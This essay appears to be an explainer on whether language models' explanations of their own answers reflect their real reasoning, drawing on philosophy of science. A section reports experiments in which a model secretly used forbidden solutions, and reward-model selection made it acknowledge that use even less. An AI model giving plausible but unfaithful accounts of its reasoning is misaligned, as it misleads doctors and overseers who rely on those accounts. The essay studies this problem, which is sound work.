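# When a plausible model explanation counts as evidence of the real reasoning

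## How language models explain their own answers

A self-explanation is a language model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer. Chatbots produce these accounts on request and often unasked. For example, a model that labels a film review negative may add that it did so because of the word "boring". Doctors, lawyers and the people who oversee AI systems may rely on these accounts when they decide whether to trust an answer. The accounts usually read well, but it is hard to establish whether they accurately describe how the model reached its answer, partly because of how these models produce text.

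### One token at a time

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, one of Meta's Llama models splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, *PatchLens*, 2026). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, each of which revises it. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. Within a layer, the calculation for one token can use the activations of earlier tokens but not later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the numbers at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the text so far is "The Colosseum is in the city of", then "Rome" has the highest probability. The system samples one token from this distribution (*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, 2024), adds it to the text and runs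 the model again for the next one.

A chatbot generates everything it writes, including its explanations, by repeatedly predicting the next token. Sarkar (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that when a user asks a model why it produced an output, the explanation is therefore "simply another execution of the language model", a new run of predictions that fits a request for reasons. To report the real mechanism, the explanation would have to draw on the activations, weights or training data that produced the output, which it can't do if the model has no access to them. On this view, asking for the answer and the explanation in a single prompt doesn't help, because the explanation still isn't grounded in the mechanism. Sarkar gives the example of the New York lawyers who filed a brief with case citations that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the citations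 by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the cases were real, but it generated that reply by the same process as the citations.

That argument depends on its "if". *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) drops the condition and states without qualification that language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs. That is too strong for the architecture that Lincroft and colleagues describe. Later tokens can draw on the activations of earlier ones, so some of the activations behind an answer remain available while the model writes its explanation in the same conversation. But nothing forces the explanation to draw on them instead of on the human explanations in the training data. A model that adds two numbers and then writes that it "carried the one" may only be reproducing schoolbook arithmetic. So the argument shows that a self-explanation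 is not guaranteed to be a readout of the earlier computation, but it leaves open whether some self-explanations are.

### Explanations after the answer and reasoning before it

It matters whether a model writes its explanation before or after its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. One system immediately answered "a sugar cube" and then justified the answer line by line. It said that a sugar cube is white but looks dark in coffee, sits on a high shelf until someone crushes it into a drink, and stays dry until someone drops it in. The answer is wrong, and the justification cannot have helped produce it, because the model wrote the justification afterwards. A self-explanation that a model writes after its answer is called a post-hoc explanation.

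Another system, given the same riddle, wrote out its reasoning first. It went through the lines, considered a pencil, a coffee bean and a candle, and chose the coffee bean. Reasoning that a model writes before its answer and can use to reach it is called a chain of thought.

In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (University of Copenhagen), Sun (2026) describes the difference using probabilities. In the sugar-cube case, the model draws an answer y from p(y | x), where x is the question, and then draws a post-hoc explanation z from p(z | x, y). In the coffee-bean case, it first draws a chain of thought r from p(r | x) and then draws y from p(y | x, r). In this formulation, the answer depends on the chain of thought but not on the post-hoc explanation.

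The formula allows the answer to depend on the chain but does not require it. In the coffee-bean transcript, the model wrote something close to nonsense just before giving the right answer. It wrote that the pencil and the candle seem to fit well because being up high or being drowned is not key to how people make or use them.

Developers now train models to write long chains of thought because doing so improves their performance on hard problems. Users of the leading commercial systems mostly can't read these chains. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tells developers that they see a summary, "never the raw chain of thought". OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a developer guide that uses the o4-mini model in its examples, describes the same practice and says that in a conversation of several steps, the system discards the reasoning tokens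 after each turn. If a user then asks why the model answered as it did, the model gives a post-hoc explanation without its own chain of thought in its input. Anthropic, by contrast, has developers send an encrypted copy of the full reasoning back with the next turn.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also point to evidence that asking a model to explain itself can change how accurate its answers are. When this happens, the explanation applies to a slightly different decision from the one the model would have made if it hadn't been asked to explain.

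### Plausibility and faithfulness

The standard terms come from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), in which Jacovi and Goldberg argued for separating two terms that were already used loosely. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it represents the process that produced the answer. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not it is faithful and whether or not the model was correct. Jacovi and Goldberg were worried about cases such as a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind in that case, because the judge has no reason to look further.

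In *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) applied the distinction between faithfulness and plausibility to the explanations large language models give for their own answers. They imagine a model, fine-tuned on old medical records, that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. Its explanation cites the patient's white blood cell count and serotonin level, which reassures the physician, but the prediction actually depends on the number of days since the patient's last visit. Changing what the prediction depends on and what the explanation cites can make the explanation faithful or unfaithful, and plausible or implausible, in all four combinations.

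| The prediction depends on | The explanation cites | Plausible? | Faithful? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blood count and serotonin | Blood count and serotonin | Yes | Yes |
| Days since the last visit | Blood count and serotonin | Yes | No |
| Days since the last visit | Days since the last visit | No | Yes |
| Days since the last visit | The patient's postcode | No | No |

If a model bases its prediction on days since the last visit and gives that as its explanation, the explanation is faithful even though the reasoning is bad. "Faithful" means only that the explanation matches the model's reasoning. A physician who reads the explanation learns that the prediction is worthless, which a physician would want to know.

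A plausible explanation can be useful even if it isn't faithful. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a student who asks for the value of 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. If the model has memorised the answer, a faithful explanation would be that it recalled it, which would teach the student nothing. The working 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 is more useful, however the model got the answer. Plausibility also depends on the reader. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a doctor may find technical language muddled even if it persuades a layperson.

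An explanation can be convincing as a description of how the model works or as a reason for its answer. An engineer who suspects that the epilepsy model relies on irrelevant details in the records might find "days since the last visit" convincing as a description of the software, but still think it a terrible reason to diagnose anyone. The table follows the more common usage, which calls an explanation plausible if it fits how people would reason about the question.

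### The missing answer key

A teacher can mark "120" against an answer key. Nobody has a key for the claim that the model got there by multiplying.

When a model's weights are public, researchers can record every activation in a run, but they have no dependable way to infer the model's reasons from them. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that nobody knows in advance which of a model's decisions correspond to concepts a person could understand. When the weights are private, outsiders lack the activations too.

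Human graders can't reliably tell whether an explanation matches the model's real reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to grade its explanations, they wouldn't need the explanations. Graders can only report how convincing they find them. Comparing the model's explanations with reference explanations written by people has a related problem. The references describe how people think the task should be done, but a faithful explanation of a mistake has to describe the reasoning that led to it.

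An explanation can help users without showing how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights the words that supposedly mattered to a model's answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon perform better with this system because they would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words. The system would therefore score well in a study that measured only user performance, even though its highlights contain no information about which words the model relied on.

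Researchers therefore measure faithfulness by proxy, under assumptions about how a model's reasoning shows up in its behaviour. Six years after Jacovi and Goldberg's paper, Sun still finds it unclear whether the current measures capture faithfulness, mere agreement among a model's outputs, or something narrower. Sun reports some early attempts to establish known answers against which these measures can be checked. In one, experts labelled chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. In another, researchers constructed tasks in which the output reveals which intermediate steps the model must have carried out. The constructed tasks seem the better approach, since Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies to expert labels unless the experts have evidence beyond the text. Sun cautions that both attempts cover only the tasks their creators chose, and a measure that does well on those may do badly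 elsewhere.

Jacovi and Goldberg also proposed judging faithfulness by degree instead of labelling explanations "faithful" or "unfaithful", because any explanation simplifies the underlying process and will depart from it for some inputs. They suggested asking how faithful an explanation is for particular tasks and inputs, and whether that is enough for its intended use.

### What training on approval rewards

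Training rewards some explanations over others, even though nobody can check whether they describe the model's real reasoning. A model first learns from an enormous body of text, most of it written by people, and picks up the forms people use to give reasons. Developers then refine it, and one of their main methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses and say which they prefer, a separate "reward model" learns to predict those preferences, and further training pushes the language model towards responses that score highly. The raters see only the text and prefer explanations that make sense to them, so, according to Agarwal and colleagues, the procedure in effect optimises for plausibility.

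Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the mathematics of this kind of pressure. In an idealised version of the training, the new probability of each response is its old probability multiplied by e^(βr) and rescaled so that the total is 1. Here r is the response's reward and β is the strength of the training. Take any trait g that a response can have. The average level of g then changes by

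Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

where Cov is the covariance, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together across the responses the model gave before this training, and Z is the rescaling factor. A trait becomes more common exactly when it already tended to go with high reward. The trait that interested Shapira and colleagues was agreement with a user's false belief: if raters lean towards responses that agree with them, the reward model can learn the same leaning and training amplifies it.

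The theorem holds for other traits too. Let g be "gives a textbook-style reason". If raters like such reasons, the model will give more of them, regardless of how it reached its answers.

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, gave a small Llama model algebra problems with a "math book" that contained the solution to each problem, and told the model not to use the solutions. The model used them anyway, and its accuracy fell by 18.1 percentage points when the researchers replaced the relevant solution with an unrelated one. The share of explanations that acknowledged the book's solutions differed by only 1.6 points between the two conditions.

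Next they selected for approval by sampling up to sixteen responses to each problem and keeping the one that a reward model scored highest. With sixteen samples, accuracy rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while acknowledgement of the forbidden solutions fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Some of the gain in accuracy may not come from using those solutions, because the reward model gives correct answers higher scores however the model reached them. But it scored correct responses lower when they acknowledged using the solutions, and it could not detect unacknowledged use.

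Training on the reward model's preferences, rather than only using them to select responses, had a similar effect. Ferreira and colleagues made eight comparisons across the algebra task and another on gender stereotypes about professions. In seven, the model relied more on the forbidden information, while its acknowledgement of that information increased more slowly or decreased. The models were small, and the researchers designed the instructions so that a true explanation would reduce the reward. The experiment is good evidence that optimizing for approval can make plausibility and faithfulness diverge, but it doesn't show how often that happens in ordinary use.

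If human approval has shaped a model, people should expect its explanations to be convincing whether or not they are true. A convincing explanation describes how the model could have reached its answer, but doesn't show that it did so that way. It therefore needs further support before it counts as evidence of the reasoning behind the answer.

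## Possible and actual explanations in science

A how-possibly explanation describes how something could have come about, and a how-actually explanation describes how it did. The distinction comes from the philosophy of history. Carl Hempel's theory of explanation, which was dominant in the 1950s, required a scientist to show that an event had to happen by deducing it from general laws and the conditions at the time. William Dray objected in 1957 that people often ask for less. If an event puzzles them because it seems impossible, they only need to be shown that it was possible.

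Dray (1968) wrote in *On Explaining How-Possibly* that an explanation can be perfectly satisfactory if it gives one or a few of the conditions an event needed, even if nobody knows which conditions would have guaranteed it. His example was a baseball commentary. The announcer says that a ball is about to hit high up on the fence, and then that the fielder has caught it. Listeners who know that the fence is twenty feet high can't see how, until they learn that the fielder climbed a ladder to the scorekeeper's platform. The ladder explains how the catch was possible, but it doesn't show that he had to catch the ball, because he could still have dropped it.

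The ladder in this example really was there, but philosophers of biology later used "how-possibly explanation" for explanations with less support. Robert Brandon (1990) held that a how-possibly explanation rests on conditions that a biologist has only guessed at. As evidence for those conditions accumulates, the explanation moves along a continuum until it counts as a how-actually explanation. Resnik (1991), in *How-possibly explanations in biology*, likewise held that how-possibly explanations lack empirical support but help biologists develop theories and find new areas to study.

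Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000), in *Thinking About Mechanisms*, argued that biologists often explain things by describing mechanisms, which are parts and activities organised so that they regularly produce some change. They added a "how-plausibly" grade between descriptions of how something possibly works and how it actually works. A how-plausibly description fits what scientists already know about the parts and what they can do. Plausibility in this sense depends on fit with the evidence, not on how convincing people find the explanation.

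### A convincing mechanism that did not exist

A protein is a chain of amino acids in a particular order, and in the early 1950s nobody knew how cells got the order right. In 1954 the physicist George Gamow suggested that proteins form directly on the DNA double helix, with amino acids fitting into holes in it. James Watson knew of evidence that proteins form in association with RNA, so he proposed that the holes were in RNA instead. The surrounding bases would give each hole its shape, each amino acid would fit into the matching hole, and neighbouring amino acids would then bond into a chain.

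Machamer and colleagues count this as a plausible mechanism. It had parts and activities that could produce an ordered chain, and it agreed with the evidence about RNA. But by 1958 biologists had found that DNA sequences differ greatly between species, while the RNA in ribosomes, where most of a cell's RNA is, hardly differs. If the ribosomes of different species are so similar, their holes can't account for such different proteins. Biologists eventually found that messenger RNA carries a copy of the DNA sequence to the ribosome, where transfer RNAs bring the amino acids and pair with the messenger RNA by hydrogen bonds.

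The explanation based on holes made protein synthesis intelligible even though the holes didn't exist. Machamer and colleagues conclude that intelligibility comes from seeing how the end result could follow, step by step, from the kinds of parts and activities a field already accepts, and doesn't depend on whether the explanation is correct.

They compare Watson's scheme with a rival one that the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew in 1953, which showed where the energy for protein synthesis comes from and where in the cell it happens. Zamecnik's scheme was right on both points, but it had an obvious gap because no step put the amino acids in order. Watson's scheme had such a step, but it was wrong, so a reader who preferred the account with fewer gaps would have chosen the false one.

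### The nerve impulse

Craver (2006), in *When mechanistic models explain*, works through a case in which a model made excellent predictions and its creators still refused to call it an explanation. A resting neuron has a voltage of about −60 to −70 millivolts across its membrane. In a nerve impulse, or action potential, the membrane briefly lets sodium and potassium ions through, and the voltage shoots up to about +35 millivolts and then falls below its resting value. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published an equation for the total current I across the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fibre:

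I = C_M dV/dt + G_K n⁴(V − V_K) + G_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + G_l(V − V_l)

Here V is how far the voltage has moved from rest. The term with C_M is the current that charges the membrane, and the other three terms are the currents carried by potassium, sodium and other ions that leak through. Each G is the membrane's maximum conductance for the corresponding ions, and V_K, V_Na and V_l are the voltages at which their net flow stops. The variables n, m and h change with voltage and time, and determine how much of the potassium and sodium conductance is available at each moment.

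Hodgkin and Huxley used this equation to derive the shape, size and threshold of the impulse, its speed along the fibre, the period afterwards when the neuron is hard to excite, and several other features. They won a Nobel Prize for this work.

Hodgkin and Huxley also had a mechanism in mind. In it, three "activation" particles in the membrane have to move from the outside to the inside before sodium can pass, and another particle can block the way. If m is the probability that any one activation particle has moved, and h is the probability that nothing is blocking, then m³h is the probability that the way is open. The sodium term can therefore be read as a description of the membrane, but they wrote that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism".

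Hodgkin and Huxley gave reasons for not treating the success of their equations as evidence for the mechanism they had in mind. Equations of a very different form would probably have predicted the behaviour equally well. Hodgkin and Huxley used two variables for sodium because this made the curves easier to fit, but they could have used one. A single variable would have suggested a different arrangement of particles, or no arrangement at all. The neuroscientist Michael Mauk later remarked that they could have put the conductances in lookup tables.

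Hodgkin and Huxley dropped an earlier hypothesis, that carriers ferry ions across the membrane, because it did not fit their recordings. But Hodgkin recalled realising that electrical measurements could give only very general information about the kind of system involved. The recordings could rule out some mechanisms but could not show which of the remaining ones was correct.

Craver therefore classes the equations by themselves as a phenomenal model, one that reproduces what a system does without describing how. Ptolemy's astronomy was also a phenomenal model, since it predicted where planets would appear but planets don't move on epicycles. Craver classes the moving particles as a how-possibly sketch. Hodgkin and Huxley also knew that changes in the membrane's permeability let ions through and that the ions carry the current. This partly explained the impulse, but they didn't know what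 changed the permeability.

Over the next decade, Bertil Hille and Clay Armstrong proposed that ions pass through water-filled pores in proteins, with separate channels for sodium and potassium and gates that open and close. Other scientists were wary. Hille remembered that at meetings of the Biophysical Society between 1965 and 1973, prominent scientists would ask anyone who used the word "channel" to say first that it implied nothing about mechanism.

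What changed their minds was a large amount of independent evidence. Researchers isolated the channel proteins and worked out their sequences. They recorded currents through single channels, altered the proteins by mutation, and looked at them with X-rays and electron microscopes. By 2000 Machamer and colleagues could give a textbook account of how a sodium channel opens:

1. A spreading change in voltage repels positive charges on a corkscrew-shaped part of the protein.
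2. The corkscrew turns and opens a pore through the membrane.
3. Hairpin-shaped parts of the protein move into the pore, and their charges make it selective for sodium.
4. Sodium ions flow into the cell and raise its voltage further.

Some features of the 1952 equations turned out to correspond roughly to features of these channels. Craver calls this merely fortuitous. That may be too strong, because one could expect equations that fit so much data to reflect something about the membrane. Still, nobody in 1952 could have known which features to take literally.

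### Craver's checklist

Craver draws on this history to make a checklist for distinguishing how-actually accounts from how-possibly ones. The checklist, which he calls preliminary and incomplete, covers the phenomenon, the parts, the activities and the organisation.

Researchers need to describe the whole phenomenon first, because a mechanism can look right if they describe only part of what it has to explain. An account of the nerve impulse should cover both normal firing in a healthy neuron and inhibiting conditions, in which the impulse fails. For example, the impulse stops when the poison tetrodotoxin blocks sodium channels or when sodium is removed from the surrounding fluid. The account should also cover modulating conditions, such as a thicker fibre or a membrane with more channels, and non-standard conditions that occur only in a laboratory, such as when an experimenter holds the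 voltage fixed. Two possible mechanisms can imply the same normal firing but different results in all these other conditions.

By-products can also separate possible explanations from actual ones. When sodium channels open, a tiny charge moves within the membrane. This "gating charge" seems to play no part in the neuron's electrical activity. But on the textbook account, it equals the charge that the corkscrew-shaped part of the channel carries across the membrane as it turns, and any rival account has to explain it too.

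Craver objects to models whose parts are useful fictions. A model of the nerve impulse built out of Swiss cheese might reproduce the shape of the impulse closely, but neurons aren't made of cheese. A real part has a stable set of properties. Scientists can detect it with techniques that don't share the same weaknesses, and they can use it to change other things. It exists in the conditions that the explanation is about, not only in some contrived preparation. It is also relevant to the phenomenon, which scientists can test by disabling the part to see whether the impulse changes and by triggering an impulse to see whether the part responds.

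Craver, following James Woodward and Judea Pearl, requires that if one thing acts on another, it should be possible to change the second by changing the first. This calls for an intervention, which changes one factor from outside while the others are held fixed. For example, one part of the sodium channel works like a ball on a chain that plugs the pore, and cutting the chain stops the channel from shutting. Activities therefore need more than a reliable link between inputs and outputs. A rooster's crow predicts the dawn, and it is even true that if the rooster were crowing, dawn would be coming, but stimulating the rooster's brain to make it crow would not make the sun rise.

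Passing this test isn't enough for a full explanation. Snell's law relates the angle at which light enters glass to the angle at which it continues, and changing one changes the other, but the law doesn't explain why light bends.

Organisation is the arrangement of the parts and activities in space and time. The ball has to be big enough to block the pore, and the channels have to open and shut in the right order. Craver is suspicious of diagrams in which arrows join boxes with labels like "encode", "process" or "represent". Such words are harmless as placeholders, but if people forget that they stand for an unknown process, they think they understand something when they don't.

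Craver argues that the distinction between possible and actual explanations matters because we want control as well as predictions. He illustrates this with experiments on chimpanzees by the psychologist Daniel Povinelli. The animals had to push a peanut out of a clear tube with a stick without letting it fall into a trap in the floor. Three of seven learned to insert the stick at the end furthest from the peanut. Povinelli then turned the tube over, so that the trap was on top and could no longer catch anything, and they kept choosing the far end. Their rule had worked well, but it didn't include what the trap did, so they couldn't tell when the trap had stopped mattering.

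Craver does not require a complete description, which would be too long to be useful. How much detail an explanation needs depends on the question. He also admits that no clear threshold of evidence separates supposed parts from real ones. Scientists can therefore use the checklist to justify moving an account towards "how-actually", but not to decide when to stop. How the checklist might apply to a language model depends on what the parts and activities of the model's reasoning could be.

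### Unfinished explanations or a kind of their own

Brandon and Resnik hold that a how-possibly explanation is a how-actually explanation that hasn't yet been confirmed. Others think it can be a different kind of explanation, which is complete but explains something else. Verreault-Julien, in *Understanding With Models*, calls the first kind "Hempel-type" and the second "Dray-type."

Tiger bush is a good example for the Hempel camp. In some dry regions, vegetation grows in bands separated by bare ground, which look like stripes from the air. Researchers can produce very similar stripes in simple computer simulations. In *How the Tiger Bush Got Its Stripes*, Bokulich (2014) asks when such a simulation explains the real pattern, and notes how little philosophers agree on where to draw the line between how-possibly and how-actually explanations. Simulations built on different assumptions about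 water and roots can all produce stripes, so resemblance alone can't show that one of them explains the real pattern. An ecologist would have to measure how water runs off the bare ground and where the roots draw it from. If the measurements matched one of the simulations, the explanation behind it would be closer to how-actually, and some of its rivals would be ruled out.

Other work in biology doesn't fit that pattern. Forber (2010), in *Confirmation and explaining how possible*, argues that explaining how something is possible serves a separate purpose, because it helps biologists decide which hypotheses are genuine rivals before they test any of them. Forber distinguishes global constraints on what is biologically possible from local ones. Pearson (2018), in *How-Possibly Explanation in Biology*, also defends a separate role for these explanations, using the embryologist Wilhelm His's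 nineteenth-century physical models of developing animals. Pearson argues that such an explanation is complete in the right context.

The clearest case is that of xeno-nucleic acids (XNAs), molecules made by synthetic biologists that store genetic information as DNA does but have a different chemical backbone. No known organism uses them. An explanation of how heredity could work with XNA is therefore not a first attempt at explaining how heredity works in mice, and no research on mice will confirm it. In their introduction to *Modeling the Possible* (2025), Knuuttila, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues complain that philosophers who study mechanisms have treated how-possibly models mainly as steps towards how-actually ones, and have overlooked their use for exploring possibilities that were never realised.

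### Two senses of "possible"

Sjölin Wirling and Grüne-Yanoff (2024), in *Epistemic and Objective Possibility in Science*, argue that people on opposite sides of such debates are often talking about different kinds of possibility. Something is epistemically possible if our present knowledge doesn't rule it out, and objectively possible if the world allows it, whatever anyone knows.

Someone who hasn't done the arithmetic may think that 391 could be prime. This is epistemically possible for that person but objectively impossible, because 391 is 17 × 23. Biologists know that mice use DNA, so it is not epistemically possible for them that mice use XNA, but a genetic system built on XNA is still objectively possible.

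Distinguishing epistemic from objective possibility removes much of the disagreement. A tiger bush simulation is a how-possibly explanation in the epistemic sense, because ecologists don't yet know whether it describes the real process. More evidence should either establish it as the actual explanation or rule it out. The XNA explanation is about an objective possibility, whose status doesn't change with more evidence.

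The two senses of possibility also require different support. Showing that an explanation is epistemically possible only requires checking that nothing known contradicts it. Showing that it is objectively possible requires positive evidence about the world, which for XNA came from making the molecules and getting them to work.

Verreault-Julien (2018), in *How could models possibly provide how-possibly explanations?*, makes the logical difference explicit. How-actually explanations establish claims about actual explanations and how-possibly explanations establish claims about possible ones, while models merely provide evidence for either sort of claim. In the notation he uses in later work, a how-actually explanation has the form "p because q", where p is the thing to explain and q is what explains it. A how-possibly explanation has the form

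◊(p because q)

where ◊ means "it is possible that". This longer claim can itself be true or false, and before judging it a person has to know which sense of "possible" is meant. It also behaves differently from the shorter one. If q and r are rival causes, "p because q" and "p because r" can't both give the whole story, but "possibly p because q" and "possibly p because r" can easily both be true. Hodgkin and Huxley were in this position in 1952. They had good support for a claim with the ◊ in front, and they warned their readers not to drop it.

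Showing that something is possible is also different from explaining how it is possible. In *How to Explain How-Possibly*, Brainard (2020) points out that a person can know that something is possible and still be unable to imagine how it could come about, which Brainard calls an imaginative frustration. A how-possibly explanation has to relieve this frustration and also be a potential explanation of why the thing is so. The baseball listener knows that the fielder caught the ball, so he knows it was possible, but he is baffled until someone mentions the ladder.

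Brainard's account describes well what people get from a good how-possibly explanation, and it also suggests why they might overrate one. An explanation can bring relief without being true, and Gamow's holes could have brought as much relief as the truth did.

In *Elucidating and embedding*, Reinhard (2025) prefers to classify how-possibly explanations by what scientists use them for rather than by the type of possibility involved. Some elucidate a phenomenon by specifying a process that could have produced it, while others embed it by showing where it sits in a space of suitably constrained possibilities. Reinhard takes examples of both from research on the origins of life, where nobody can observe the original event and scientists need both kinds of explanation. An account of how life might have begun is much more informative if scientists also know how many other accounts the same constraints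 allow.

### Possibility from ignorance

If an explanation is epistemically possible for someone whenever their knowledge doesn't rule it out, then people who know less have more possible explanations. *Three Strategies for Salvaging Epistemic Value in Deep Neural Network Modeling* (Verreault-Julien, 2023) raises this as a puzzle for anyone who thinks such explanations are valuable just because they are possible.

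His example is the unusual blood clots that some people developed after receiving AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine in early 2021. Sabine Eichinger, a haematologist in Vienna, said at the time that the cause might be the vector (the modified virus used in the vaccine), an additive, or something in the production process, and that she didn't know which. Later evidence supported the hypothesis that the vaccine was responsible and pointed to the vector. A layperson asked the same question would have had a longer list of epistemic possibilities than Eichinger, because the layperson's knowledge would have excluded fewer explanations, but it would be strange to call the longer list better.

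Eichinger's list was useful because of the explanations she had been able to leave off it, although a longer list is less likely to omit the true one. Saying that nothing rules out an explanation means much more when the speaker knows many facts that could have ruled it out.

Ignorance can also come from the method that produced the explanation. Philosophers call a process epistemically opaque if people don't know or understand the features they would need to judge its results. In the published version of the argument, a chapter of *Modeling the Possible*, Verreault-Julien imagines two haematologists who start with the same evidence about the clots. One fits a statistical model to the available data and finds that the vaccine may be the cause. The other asks a large language model and gets the same answer. The explanation is epistemically possible for both, but it is much less clear that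 they are equally justified in taking it seriously.

A model's good record of correct answers wouldn't fully establish that a possible explanation based on it is the actual one. Verreault-Julien recalls an image classifier that told wolves from huskies very accurately on its test pictures by checking for snow in the background. People could have trusted its answers on similar pictures, but they would have been mistaken if they had inferred from those answers what makes an animal a wolf. Justification for believing a network's outputs doesn't automatically extend to explanations that people build on them.

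Verreault-Julien's chapter offers three ways an explanation from an opaque process can still have value. One is that people may understand the relevant part of the process even if they don't understand all of it. Researchers trained a network to predict how long it takes to spot an object of any given colour against a forest or a desert, because testing all 16,777,216 colours on volunteers was impractical. The results suggested that tigers may be orange because their prey can't tell orange from green. Nobody could follow every calculation in the network, but only the colour of the object varied between images of the same scene. The researchers also tested 25 of the colours on people and found the predictions held up.

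Another way is to state clearly what kind of possibility the evidence supports. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough neural network can approximate practically any function from inputs to outputs. If the brain's processing of images is such a function, then some network can approximate it. The proof is solid support for this mathematical possibility, but it doesn't show that any particular network has learned the brain's function, let alone that it computes the function the way the brain does.

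An explanation may be worth pursuing before anyone has good reason to believe it. Users of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, can't see why it predicts one shape and not another. During the pandemic, researchers used its predictions about coronavirus proteins to suggest why some variants spread faster, but said that laboratory work would have to confirm the structures. Another team used a predicted structure to guide and check its electron microscope measurements of the same protein.

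In all these cases the network helps to explain something else, such as a tiger's coat or a virus. When a language model explains its own answer, the opaque system is itself the thing to be explained. People who don't know how it reached the answer can rule out very little, so almost any sensible account of its reasoning stays epistemically possible, including accounts that contradict each other. For example, a physician who knows nothing about the workings of the model that predicts epilepsy from medical records can't rule out that it used the blood count, the days since the last visit or the patient's postcode. An engineer who knows that the model never received the postcode can rule that out, and so has fewer possible explanations than the physician but understands the model better.

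Verreault-Julien's three defences don't support self-explanations equally. Partial understanding of the process would help most, but it requires some knowledge of the computation, which the explanation's text alone doesn't supply. A proof that some network can add numbers by carrying digits would show that "I carried the one" is objectively possible for a network, but not that this network did it. The remaining defence is that a self-explanation may be worth testing, which is often true. The researchers who used AlphaFold knew how to test its predictions because they could measure the protein. To test a model's account of its reasoning, researchers first have to identify what to measure in the model.

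## What a model's real reasoning could be

"How the model actually reached its answer" can mean at least four things, and a self-explanation can be true in one sense and false in another.

Suppose a language model reads a patient's record and rates the risk of heart disease as high or low. The patient is 58, smokes and has a systolic blood pressure of 165. The model writes a few sentences of reasoning and rates the risk as high. When a doctor asks why, it replies that the patient's blood pressure is high.

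### Four readings of one explanation

The reply could be about which features of the input affected the answer. It is then true if a lower blood pressure, with the rest of the record unchanged, would have changed the rating. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses this idea to define faithfulness. Researchers insert a detail into an input and check whether the decision changes and whether the explanation mentions the detail. The explanation is faithful if it mentions a detail that changed the decision or omits one that didn't.

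This definition can miss a real influence. If smoking and blood pressure are each enough for a high rating, changing either one alone makes no difference, so neither counts as an influence, even though changing both would lower the rating.

The reply could instead be about the internal steps that led to the answer. It is then true if the network worked out that 165 is high and used that result. But the network could have reached "high" in another way, for example by recalling the rating from a well-known textbook case in its training data that matched the record.

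The reply could also describe a general tendency, in which case it is true if the model generally rates patients with higher blood pressure as being at greater risk. Explanations that mention goals usually have to be read this way. If the explanation had been that missing heart disease is worse than raising a false alarm, one record couldn't settle whether that was true. The doctor would have to look at many borderline records to see whether the model tends to rate them "high", and whether it does so less often when the follow-up tests would be dangerous. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) uses a related standard, under which a faithful explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar inputs. That standard doesn't require any particular internal steps.

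Finally, the reply could be about the steps the model wrote down. In that case, it is true if the chain of thought gives blood pressure as a reason. Anyone who can see the chain can check this, but the check doesn't establish whether the answer depended on those steps.

Suppose the network did recall the textbook case. If the patient's blood pressure had been 120, his record wouldn't have matched the case, and the network would have worked out a low rating from the figures. The model usually rates patients with higher blood pressure as at greater risk, but its chain of thought for this patient mentions only his age and smoking.

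| Reading | "Because his blood pressure is high" is true if | In this case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Input features | A lower pressure would have changed the rating | True |
| Internal steps | The network judged the pressure to be high and used that judgement | False |
| Standing disposition | The model generally gives higher ratings to patients with higher pressure | True |
| Written steps | The chain of thought gives blood pressure as a reason | False |

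Changing the blood pressure wouldn't show the doctor that the network had recalled the rating from the textbook. With a blood pressure of 180, the record wouldn't match the textbook, but the network would still work out a high rating from the figures. The recall still matters because the recalled rating could be wrong if medical advice has changed since the textbook came out.

Sun notes that the results of faithfulness tests vary between tasks and models. Based on the four readings, one possible reason is that a test that changes the inputs and a test that examines the internal steps can give conflicting results for the same explanation without either being wrong.

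### Craver's checklist for a language model

Craver's checklist for how-actually explanations asks about the phenomenon, the parts, the activities and the organisation. It applies most directly to internal steps.

For the heart-disease model, the phenomenon could be one rating, the probability of that rating, or the pattern of ratings across patients. Normal conditions are ordinary records. An account of the model's reasoning should also predict what happens when the blood pressure is missing, given in different units, or moved to the end of the record. Non-standard conditions are those that only researchers create, for example by overwriting some of the activations halfway through a run, much as they might hold a neuron's voltage fixed in the laboratory.

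The parts could be single neurons, each of which contributes one number to the activations, or patterns across many neurons. Craver warned against parts that are only useful fictions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt three conditions from Jacqueline Harding for saying that a pattern of activations represents a property. Applied to high blood pressure, they are:

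- **Information:** researchers can tell from the pattern whether the patient's pressure is high.
- **Use:** the model's ratings get worse if researchers remove that information.
- **Misrepresentation:** if researchers copy the pattern into a run on a patient with normal pressure, the model becomes more likely to treat that patient's pressure as high.

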